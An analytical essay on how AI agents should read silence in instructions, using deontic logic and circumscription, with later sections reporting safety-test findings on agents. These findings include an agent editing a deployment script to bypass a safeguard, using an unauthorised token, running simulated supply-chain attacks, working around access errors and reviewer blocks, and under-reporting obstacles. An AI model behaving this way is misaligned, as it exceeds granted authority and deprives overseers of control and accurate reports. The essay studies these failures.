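Philosophers of law have argued for decades about whether silence can amount to permission. Much of the debate depends on von Wright's distinction between weak permission, which needs only the absence of a ban, and strong permission, which somebody has to grant. If the supervisor's two sentences are the only norms, deleting the temporary files is strongly permitted, while emailing the client is only weakly permitted.

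The traditional way to close a gap in the law is to apply the principle that what is not prohibited is permitted. The Argentine philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that this principle is ambiguous. In the weak sense, "permitted" just means "not prohibited", so the principle is true of every set of rules but adds nothing to any of them. In the strong sense, "permitted" means that somebody has granted a permission, so the principle is often false, because the absence of a ban doesn't show that anybody did. A lawmaker can still close the gap by enacting the principle as a further rule, but logic alone doesn't close it.

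The same argument works against default-deny. "What is not permitted is prohibited" is trivial if "not permitted" means "prohibited". If it means "not explicitly permitted", it is a substantive rule that somebody has to adopt. Neither permission nor denial follows logically from the supervisor's silence, so either reading needs a justification.

Alchourrón and Bulygin also distinguished norms from norm-propositions. As Åqvist explains, a norm prescribes that someone must, may or must not do something, while a norm-proposition reports what some authority has prescribed. "The email is not permitted" could be either. As a report that the supervisor's instruction contains no permission to send the email, it is true, and the agent can check this without circumscription by reading two sentences. As a norm, it forbids the agent to send the email, and that prohibition doesn't follow from the report.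 When the agent minimizes "permitted" and then obeys the result, it treats the report as a norm.

There is a serious argument for permission. Joseph Raz held that the law has no gap where it is merely silent, because it is a necessary truth that we are legally free to do what there is no conclusive legal reason against. Bulygin replied that Raz had mistaken a weak permission for an answer. But Raz's principle has some appeal to someone deciding what to do, because if there is nothing against sending the email, it's hard to see why the agent should wait.

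Raz's principle depends on which reasons exist, but the agent knows only the ones the supervisor wrote down. To get from "she stated no objection" to "there is no objection", the agent has to assume that her list of objections is complete, which is the closed-world assumption again.

There is also a good argument for denial. Monti (2013), in *Sin permiso*, reconstructs Alf Ross's case against separate permissive norms. Roughly, Ross thought that telling people what they may do guides them only if it makes an exception to something they would otherwise have to avoid. If so, "You may delete the temporary files" had a point only because the agent wasn't free to delete them before. A standard answer is that an explicit permission can also guard against later bans. If a colleague later tells the agent to delete nothing, the agent has to resolve two conflicting instructions instead of simply obeying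 one. And even if Ross is right about the deletion, the permission implies only an earlier ban on deleting files, not one on emailing clients.

The agent's position gives better support for denial. Many legal systems apply both closing rules. Private citizens may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, but officials may use their powers only as the law authorizes. The agent is more like an official, because the files, the mail account and the relationship with the client belong to someone else, and the agent has access to them for a purpose. This seems the best reason to treat an unmentioned use of that access as unauthorized. But officials usually have whatever incidental powers their duties require, and a similar power would let the agent read the configuration file.

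*Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) analyses both weak and strong permission within a family of logics that derive obligations from given conditions, so a designer doesn't have to choose between the two concepts. The designer can accurately represent the email as weakly but not strongly permitted, but still has to decide what the agent does next.

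Judges face this decision too. Navarro reports Bulygin's view that a judge who reaches a gap in the law has discretion. The judge has the authority to use it and normally has to decide the case. The agent may not have that authority, but unlike the judge, it can often ask the person who wrote the rule.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the supervisor doesn't want the email. An unwanted email does 100 units of harm, and a wanted one brings 2 units of benefit. Asking her first does 0.5 units of harm by interrupting her, and she answers at once and correctly. We measure each choice by its expected loss compared with what the agent would have done if it had known her wishes.

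| What the agent does | Expected loss if an unwanted email costs 100 | Expected loss if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| sends the email | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |
| doesn't send it | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 |
| asks first | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the loss from a mistake is 100, asking is best, and refusing is better than sending even though the supervisor would welcome 19 out of 20 such emails. When the loss is 10, sending and asking are tied, and both are better than refusing. The instruction and its minimal models are the same in both columns.

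More generally, let p be the probability that the action is unwanted, C its cost if it is, G the gain if it is wanted, and q the cost of asking. The expected losses are pC for acting, (1 − p)G for refusing and q for asking. Acting is better than refusing when

C/G < (1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.05, the right-hand side is 19, so refusing is better than acting only if an unwanted email does more than 19 times as much harm as a wanted one does good. If a wanted email does 2 units of good, an unwanted one must do more than 38 units of harm.

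Even then, refusing isn't the best choice as long as the loss from asking is below 1.9. If the supervisor is on a plane and the loss from waiting for her answer is 3, the agent should refuse when the loss from a mistake is 100 and send the email when it is 10. Refusing is also best if the action is very likely to be unwanted, but with the numbers in the table it beats asking only when p is above 0.75. Default denial is therefore justified mostly when nobody can answer in time.

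Asking can also be the wrong choice. Suppose reading the configuration file has a probability of 0.001 of being unwanted and would cause a loss of 10 if it were. The expected loss from reading it is 0.01, so a question that causes a loss of 0.5 is 50 times as bad. An agent that asked about every such step would be a nuisance, and the supervisor might start approving its requests without reading them. If she approves everything, asking about the email no longer prevents unwanted emails. If unwanted emails cause a loss of 100, the expected loss from asking is 0.5 for the question plus 5 for the emails, compared with 5 for sending them without asking.

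Saltzer and Schroeder also favor fail-safe defaults because people notice a wrong refusal sooner than a wrong permission. We could represent this by lowering the loss from refusing. If the supervisor notices an hour later that the email is missing and tells the agent to send it, most of the 2 units aren't lost.

### Where would the numbers come from?

McCarthy would object that the agent usually can't set up such a calculation. He had already pointed out that people don't start by considering sea monsters, and his 1986 draft adds that probabilities require a sample space, a list of all the possibilities that is normally fixed in advance. Circumscription lets us conjecture that the cases we know about are the only ones, and we don't have to change the axioms if another turns up.

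McCarthy wrote in 1990 that those who would replace "birds fly" with a probabilistic rule hadn't worked out exactly which probabilistic sentences to use. In *A Lot of Concepts*, McCarthy (1999) says that open common-sense situations have no apparent overall sample space. We can create one by limiting the events we consider, but this requires non-monotonic reasoning, which a person usually does informally before starting the calculation. He says he doesn't know the techniques a program would need to do it.

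This is a fair criticism of the table, which has only two possibilities, "wanted" and "unwanted", and a single number for everything that could go wrong. Whoever chose 100 had to think of the ways an email can do harm and decide which to leave out. They may not have thought, for example, that the client is suing the company and her lawyers will read the email.

But we often don't need exact numbers. If the harm of an unwanted email is 100, asking is the best choice whenever the probability that the email is unwanted is between 0.005 and 0.75. An agent that can only judge that "she probably wouldn't mind, but she might" knows enough to ask. Asking also helps with harms the agent hasn't thought of, because the supervisor may know about the lawsuit.

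An agent that doesn't calculate still makes an assumption about how the harm of a mistake compares with the benefit of a success. If one unmentioned action in 20 is unwanted, an agent that always refuses behaves as if every mistake did more than 19 times as much harm as a success does good, while an agent that always acts behaves as if no mistake did. Each agent applies its assumption to every action, whether the action affects a configuration file or a client.

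Under McCarthy's own account of rough probabilities, circumscription cannot represent a harm that is unlikely but serious enough to worry about, which is the usual reason for caution. The account has only three grades of probability: infinitesimal (smaller than any positive number), infinitesimally close to one, and everything in between. If "emails are normally welcome" means that the probability of an unwanted one is infinitesimal, then the expected loss from sending an email is also infinitesimal, however large the finite harm, so the agent should always send it. If a probability of 0.05 counts as "in between" instead, it falls in the same grade as 0.95.

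McCarthy acknowledges that circumscription "does not provide for weighing evidence" and suits cases where the information permits a snap decision. He adds that this is true of many cases that people nominally treat as weighing evidence. That seems right for much of what the agent does. It doesn't need to weigh evidence to list a directory, or to leave alone a file that the legal department has put on hold. The email is harder because it is neither obviously harmless nor obviously forbidden.

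### The vase in the way

Another approach is to fill gaps in the task description with norms that the supervisor and the agent's designers already follow. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the rewards that designers give AI systems with contracts between people. Contracts almost always leave things out, even when they look complete. If a contract says "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200", the parties presumably don't mean that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

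Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons for such omissions, and the supervisor's silence means something different under each. She may not have thought of the email, in which case her silence is no evidence of what she wants. She may have thought it not worth spelling out, in which case she is relying on the agent to know what is usual. Or she may have planned to decide later, when she knows more, which they call "planned renegotiation" in the case of contracts. She is then in effect inviting the agent to ask.

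Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot gets a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around it. She knows that courts and customs add implied terms to the contract, and that she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke the vase. The top of the birdcage is likewise an implied term.

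Implied terms don't always restrict the worker. They bind the employer too, so she doesn't have to finish the job if he locks her out. Nor do they require her to change as little as possible. Suppose the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, and nobody cares about the vase. Then she should knock it over if she has to. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers can't build in a fixed list of norms, and that an AI system would have to learn to predict what a community would judge wrongful in each context.

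On this view, whether the agent may email the client depends on where it works. In an office where staff always tell clients about maintenance, the supervisor may not have mentioned the email because she takes it for granted. In a law firm, she may not have mentioned it because nobody there would write to a client unasked. This view explains better than a fixed rule of permission or denial why people so rarely need to spell such things out.

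Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer this as a research proposal, though, and as a conjecture about what any robust solution will need. An agent new to the office may not know its customs. What the community would condemn can also differ from what the supervisor wants, since she may prefer to do things her own way. When even a human worker can't tell what the norms require, they expect her to turn to courts or lawyers, and they leave open whether robots will need their own institutions.

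Economics also has a result about who should make a decision that a contract doesn't cover. If two parties can't write a complete contract, their joint profit is highest when the assets, and the right to decide that comes with them, belong to the party whose unwritten decisions affect that profit more. The result is about things like firms, but the idea roughly applies to the agent. The agent's choices matter most when it is working out which files to read to find the temporary ones, so it should be free to make those choices. Writing to the client mostly affects a relationship that the supervisor manages and the agent barely knows, which is a reason to leave that decision to her. The agent can do that by asking her as well as by refusing to write.

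## Can the rule be applied to tasks given to language-model agents in ordinary language?

An agent built on a language model usually gets its task in English and acts by writing commands. To apply circumscription to such an agent, a person or program has to translate the instruction into logic, describe each proposed command in the same terms, and then work out the minimal models. Circumscription covers only the third step. McCarthy set the first aside in 1980 by assuming that the river puzzle had already been translated from English into logic.

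The second step is harder than it looks because the results of circumscription depend on the predicates used to express the facts. For an agent's commands, a different choice of predicates can reverse the answer. McCarthy suggested choosing predicates partly by which ones allow the most useful circumscriptions. He also thought it might be possible to state some facts in a form that doesn't depend on the choice of language.

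### One command with two descriptions

Suppose the supervisor writes, "You may run the cleanup script." The script clears old records out of a database, but its current version also does something the supervisor didn't mention: it deletes the customer table, which holds every customer's details. If the agent runs the script, "it ran the cleanup script" and "it deleted the customer table" are both correct descriptions of what it did.

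Let r be running the script and d be deleting the table. The only given fact is permitted(r), so circumscribing "permitted" makes r the only permitted action. It follows that

permitted(d) ↔ d = r.

Deleting the table is permitted if and only if it is the same action as running the script. In the temporary files example, we could safely assume that emailing the client and deleting the files were different actions. Here the answer depends on whether deleting the table and running the script are different actions, and the formula doesn't settle that.

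An agent that hasn't opened the script might follow McCarthy's suggestion to assume that two names stand for different things unless the facts show otherwise. It would conclude that it is allowed to run the script but not to delete the customer table. It would then run the script, which would delete the table.

If we instead say that one command performs two actions, we need a rule for commands with several descriptions. If every description must be permitted, the agent can do nothing, because any command also uses some memory and perhaps adds a line to a log, and nobody gives permission for those. If one permitted description is enough, the supervisor has permitted anything the script might contain. Cedar's rule, applied to descriptions, would require at least one permitted description and no forbidden ones. It would also permit this command, since nobody has forbidden deleting the table.

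A designer could avoid these extremes by choosing a short list of descriptions that matter. The verdict then depends on the list:

| What "permitted" applies to | What the supervisor's sentence permits | Verdict on the command |
|---|---|---|
| scripts, by name | the cleanup script | permitted |
| changes to data | nothing | not permitted |
| both, with a rule that permission for a script extends to its effects | the script and whatever it does | permitted |

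All three rows are default-deny readings of the same sentence, because the agent minimizes permissions in each. The first reading is right if the supervisor wrote the script and wants the table gone. The second is right if a colleague added the deletion by mistake last week, although it would also stop the script from clearing out old records, which is the script's purpose.

A limit on outcomes is less sensitive to wording. A command that deletes the customer table violates the condition "the customer table must still exist afterwards" however we describe the command. This condition has the form of Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" conditions. It is close to the language-independent statement McCarthy hoped for, but someone has to think of the customer table before they can write it.

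### An agent that writes its own actions

In the earlier examples, the agent chose among a few actions, such as reading the configuration file and emailing the client. But a coding agent may have a single tool that runs any command it writes. It can write an unlimited number of different commands, and it can put a thousand of them in a file and run the file with a single command.

Minimization doesn't strictly need a finite list, since "only r is permitted" already forbids actions that nobody has named. The hard part is deciding whether a new command is a case of r. No general method can tell from a program's text whether it will ever delete the table, because such a method would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. A checker can recognize many programs as clearly safe or destructive, but it needs a default for the rest.

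An agent that can edit files can also change what a permission covers. If it may both edit and run the cleanup script, then permission to "run the cleanup script" covers whatever the agent writes in it.

Something similar happened when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. The company's report on its safety tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a user who asked for emergency changes to be deployed directly from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch. Astra changed the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to deploy with it. Its actions can be described both as deploying the changes and as weakening the safeguard, but the user had asked only for the first.

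In another case, a user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results when certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every action available in its chat, source-control and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions. This counts as one action if it is described as "set up the helper", but it also gives permission for everything the helper does afterwards.

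A designer can restore a fixed list by replacing the command line with narrow tools, such as one that deletes files in a single folder. The designer then decides in advance which descriptions exist, and the agent can't invent new ones. This also prevents the agent from doing things the designer didn't foresee, which is often what people wanted a code-writing agent for.

### Can language models reason with "normally"?

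A language model could do the translating and describing itself. To do this well, it would have to interpret "clients are normally told about maintenance" as allowing exceptions, and draw the right conclusions when it finds one.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. Many of the patterns, including Tweety, the penguins and Nixon, come from the literature that followed McCarthy and Reiter. For each pattern, the researchers wrote one example by hand and produced 19 more with the help of a language model. The models had to answer yes or no to questions such as whether we can "defeasibly infer" that Mary isn't an adult, given that adults have driving licences and Mary doesn't have one.

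Several of the leading models did well on many of the patterns, but results varied widely between models. A few solved examples helped some models slightly. Asking models to reason step by step before answering often lowered their accuracy. Among models that scored above 75% without this instruction, accuracy fell by 11.14% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.74%, so the effect differed greatly between models.

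Most models also made one of two more basic mistakes. Some failed to distinguish a default conclusion from one that follows by strict logic. Others read sentences like "birds fly" as "all birds fly". The second mistake is serious for an agent that passes its translation to a logical checker. If the agent translates "clients don't want emails from us" as a strict rule and then learns that one client does want them, the translated sentences contradict each other and have no models, minimal or otherwise. If it had translated the sentence as a default, it could treat this client as abnormal without contradiction.

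Which answer counts as right in the question about Mary can depend on the circumscription policy. If we minimize abnormal adults and let "adult" vary, we conclude that Mary isn't an adult. If "adult" is fixed, she may be an adult without a licence, so we can't tell whether she is one. Kirkpatrick and Sterken count the inference as a good default, which matches the first policy. That kind of policy gave the wrong result for an agent deciding whether a file is under legal hold.

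They score the models against experts' judgements, which can differ from those of ordinary people. One pattern concerns Fido, a three-legged dog. Dogs normally have four legs and hair, and the experts' standard is to conclude that Fido still has hair. Kirkpatrick and Sterken note that people often resist such inferences about something that is already an exception to another rule. McCarthy had the same doubt about the man whose wife lives in Vancouver and whose employer is in Toronto. A model that scores perfectly might therefore still draw conclusions that a supervisor wouldn't.

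The 28 models include Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B, which are much weaker than the agents of late 2026, so the scores are probably out of date. The result about step-by-step reasoning is harder to apply to current models, because developers now train most leading models to reason before they answer, and asking them to do so may have a different effect.

### Filling in what a prompt leaves out

Kirkpatrick and Sterken's questions supply the defaults, but in an ordinary task the language model has to supply them itself. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". In logical terms, such a prompt has several models (interpretations that satisfy it), and its writer would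 accept only some of them.

The researchers chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming and error analysis, keeping only those that at least one of three people considered important. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20, and used a short program or another language model to check the outputs against all 20. People agreed with the language model's results 95.6% of the time.

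Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by up to 93.1%. Still, in 41.1% of cases the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which the researchers count as guessing it. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather when it matters.

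The low figure for conditional requirements is the most relevant to permissions, because whether the supervisor minds an email usually depends on circumstances, such as who the client is and what the email reveals. But Yang and colleagues studied what the output should contain, not what the agent may do. Default-deny only removes actions, so it wouldn't supply a missing weather warning or the missing top of the birdcage.

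Their results also suggest two advantages for a formal rule, the first of which is stability. When developers updated a model, its performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements got worse by more than 20%, almost twice the share among stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made its answers to the same prompts 48% less likely to be easy to skim. So an update can change how a model handles what a supervisor left unsaid, even if she hasn't changed the instruction. With circumscription, the same sentences and the same policy always have the same minimal models.

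The other advantage of a logical checker is that it doesn't become less reliable as the list of requirements grows, though it may take longer to finish. The models followed each requirement less reliably as the prompt stated more of them, and performance could drop by 19%. This limits how much stating everything can help an underspecified prompt.

Yang and colleagues propose searching automatically for the requirements worth stating and leaving out those the model already meets. Their methods improved accuracy by 4.8% on average over the alternatives, and one also shortened the prompts by 43%. This resembles the birdcage convention, under which the customer mentions only the exceptions. But no agreement holds the model to that convention, and after the next update it may no longer meet the requirements that were left out.

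The tests used models such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The stronger models guessed correctly more often, with o3-mini at 44.7%, and newer ones may do better still.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier work in which conversational systems sometimes hedged, refused or asked for clarification, rather than guessing, when a request left too much open. It also cites a system that rewrites the user's instruction to fill in the gaps before answering, which improved its responses. A supervisor could read the rewritten instruction before the agent acts and see whether the agent has assumed that it may email the client.

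### When the agent has to stop and ask

OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions and includes a "confirmation policy" in its instructions. Under this policy, the agent must stop and get the user's approval before some actions, such as making a purchase or sending certain messages. In the terms of the earlier calculations, the policy adds narrower rules that take priority over the general default. These rules require the agent to ask the user first, rather than permitting or forbidding the action.

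OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing, project-management and sales software. It made the tasks difficult by including ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lower numbers are better.

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
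|---|---|---|---|---|
| any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| unauthorized purchase or payment | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| private data leaving the company | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate of unwanted outcomes but made little difference to Astra's. It helped both models most with payments, perhaps because a payment is easy to recognize however it is described, while whether a message needs approval depends on what it reveals and to whom. Switching from Sol to Astra reduced unwanted outcomes more than adding the policy to Sol did, so training seems to matter more here than the written rule. The figures count only unwanted outcomes, not how often the agent interrupted someone with a needless question.

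OpenAI also writes in the system card that, in many cases, a well-aligned model should know an action is inappropriate even if nobody has blocked it and it would help with the task. This expectation is closer to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's implied terms than to default-deny, because the agent has to know which unmentioned actions people would object to.

The company finds that coding agents often do the opposite and treat silence as permission. It traces most of their misbehaviour to eagerness to finish and to assuming that actions are allowed unless "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". This is an especially strong form of the default-permit reading, since it allows even actions that are ambiguously prohibited.

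To estimate how often this happens, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Sol and Astra each produce a new ending, while another model simulated the results of their commands. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Milder flags were far more common, at 13.62% for Astra and 19.46% for Sol.

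In one of the serious cases, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The request covered debugging, but nobody had given permission to use the token. Default-deny would have stopped this only if using the token counted as a separate action. If permission extended to every required step, the token's use would have been allowed, as with the colleague's password.

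These rates are low, but a company with thousands of agents would still see such cases regularly. The rates also come from the developer's own tests and exclude any cases the monitor missed.

### A second model as gatekeeper

A permission layer checks an agent's actions from outside, so it doesn't rely on the agent to read its instructions correctly. OpenAI's Codex has one called Auto-review. The designer specifies a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where the agent can work without affecting the rest. When certain commands would run outside the sandbox, a second model judges whether they are safe. If it finds a command unsafe, Auto-review blocks it and tells the agent not to try anything substantively similar.

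Cedar denies any request that no policy matches. Auto-review neither allows nor denies a command just because nobody listed it. The sandbox boundary determines only which commands the reviewer must judge. This suits an agent that writes its own commands, because nobody has to list them beforehand. But the reviewer faces the same problem as the agent with the cleanup script. If it sees only the command "run the cleanup script", it may approve the deletion of the customer table.

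The instruction to avoid similar actions also depends on how we describe the actions. Suppose Auto-review blocks a command that deletes the customer table, and the agent then renames the table so that no program can find it. The two actions are different if we describe them as commands, but much the same if we describe them by their effect on the company's software.

OpenAI tested what agents do just after Auto-review blocks an action. The agent could stop, look for a safer method, retry something similar or exploit a flaw in the reviewer's setup. Sol retried or exploited the flaw in 5% of trials. Most of these were retries of a similar command, and it exploited the flaw in 0.3% of all trials. Astra did not retry or exploit the flaw in any trial.

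None of these evaluations gives an agent circumscription as a rule for reading its instructions, and neither do Kirkpatrick and Sterken or Yang and colleagues. They show which mistakes a translator or reviewer is likely to make, but not whether an agent would do better with a circumscriptive checker than with Auto-review.

### Silence about the internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, ran a test whose instructions had the same form as "You may delete the temporary files. Do not touch the archive." According to OpenAI's account of outside cybersecurity evaluations, the agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. The prompt listed the networks to attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had also switched on live internet access so that the agents could download tools, but the rest of the internet was on neither list.

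AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks. An agent that minimized permissions would have read the task the same way, while one that minimized prohibitions would have concluded that it could attack any website the prompt didn't name. In its account, OpenAI counts 19 events from this evaluation, two involving Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

Before Astra's release, AISI designed another test, which allows a comparison between instructions that don't mention a limit and instructions that state one. It put the model in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated every response, so nothing real was at risk. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that others rely on.

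According to OpenAI's system card, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%), a drop of about 97%.

A default-deny reading might have done the same without the extra sentence, if Astra had applied it. But Astra considered the scope in every run in a group that AISI chose as more likely to go wrong. The extra sentence may therefore have worked by making the limit harder to argue away, not only by pointing it out.

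Ordinary norms about fraud should also have stopped it, since the attacks included inventing false identities to deceive software developers. An employee who did this couldn't excuse it by saying that her instructions hadn't mentioned it. Default-deny gives the right answer here, but so does any reading that includes those norms.

AISI published its own report on 28 September 2026, with higher figures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed attacks in 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. The system card's 12% comes from a separate report, so the difference between 12% and 29.2% doesn't show that the model got worse in between. Help Net Security also reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack when new instructions limited the exercise to a list of local systems.

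AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks. The model also often suspected it was in a simulation, and may behave differently when it believes the targets are real. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

### "Use your best judgement"

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. According to the system card, Astra tried to ask in 81% of cases and went ahead with only automated replies in 27%.

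Minimizing permissions doesn't prevent this mistake. Suppose we translate the reply as "any action the agent judges best is permitted". If the agent judges the attack best, permission follows by ordinary logic, and minimization can't remove it. The mistake is that we accept the reply as one of the facts. Circumscription starts from a set of accepted sentences and doesn't check who wrote them. This reply was automatic. Its sender hadn't read the question, and it didn't come from anyone with the authority to permit an attack.

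A better translation might be "the agent may choose among actions already in scope", which does not add permission for the attack. A supervisor who answers her agent's questions with "whatever you think best" probably means something like this, but she would need to say so.

### Ignoring a limit that someone has stated

The two runs in which Astra attacked despite the clearer instructions are a different kind of failure. If the instructions rule out internet targets, no model of them, minimal or not, permits attacking one. Default-deny and default-permit both forbid the attack, so an agent that attacks anyway hasn't misread something the instructions left unsaid.

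Adding the axiom "the agent does only what is permitted" doesn't help. If "does" is allowed to vary, the agent can conclude from the axiom that it won't attack. That conclusion only predicts the agent's behaviour. No choice of what to minimize makes the agent obey, and if it attacks, the prediction is false.

Two more tests in the system card show that the two kinds of failure don't always occur together. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system, without explicitly banning attacks on it. In the other, the agent was doing office work and ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. The table also includes the test of Auto-review. All the figures are for the models' highest reasoning setting.

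| What stood in the agent's way | Sol went ahead anyway | Astra went ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| no explicit ban, but a target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| a refusal by Auto-review | 5% | 0% |

Astra left the unmentioned target alone every time but looked for a way around 19% of the warnings. The tests are too different to compare closely, since most of the warnings concerned minor matters and the planted target took real effort to attack, but they suggest that an agent can be better at recognizing unstated limits than at respecting stated ones. Sol did much better with an explicit refusal than with a warning, perhaps because the refusal also ruled out similar attempts.

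An access error might mean "you may not read this file" or only "this method doesn't work". An agent that assumes the second meaning has misread what was left unsaid, and a default that treats access errors as prohibitions would help. If the agent understands the prohibition and looks for a way around it, only better training or an outside barrier would help.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved model, in October 2026, but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. The model tended to do more than it was authorised to do, without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

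That phrase covers both kinds of failure, and the news reports don't give separate rates for them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. The model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before the task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles.

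The trade-off between the email and the configuration file also applies to a model's overall behavior. If developers reward an agent for getting past every obstacle, it may learn to treat a missing permission as another obstacle, but if they reward it for stopping whenever the instructions don't mention an action, it won't read the configuration file. A single default for all unmentioned actions can't fix both problems, and the improvement in one may well have contributed to the decline in the other.

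In November 2026 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. As long as that cutoff holds, an agent in training can't attack an outside website, however it reads its instructions.

According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performs about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. A supervisor relies on those reports to correct her instructions. If the agent tells her that the cleanup succeeded but doesn't mention that it had to override an access error, she won't know that her instructions had a gap.
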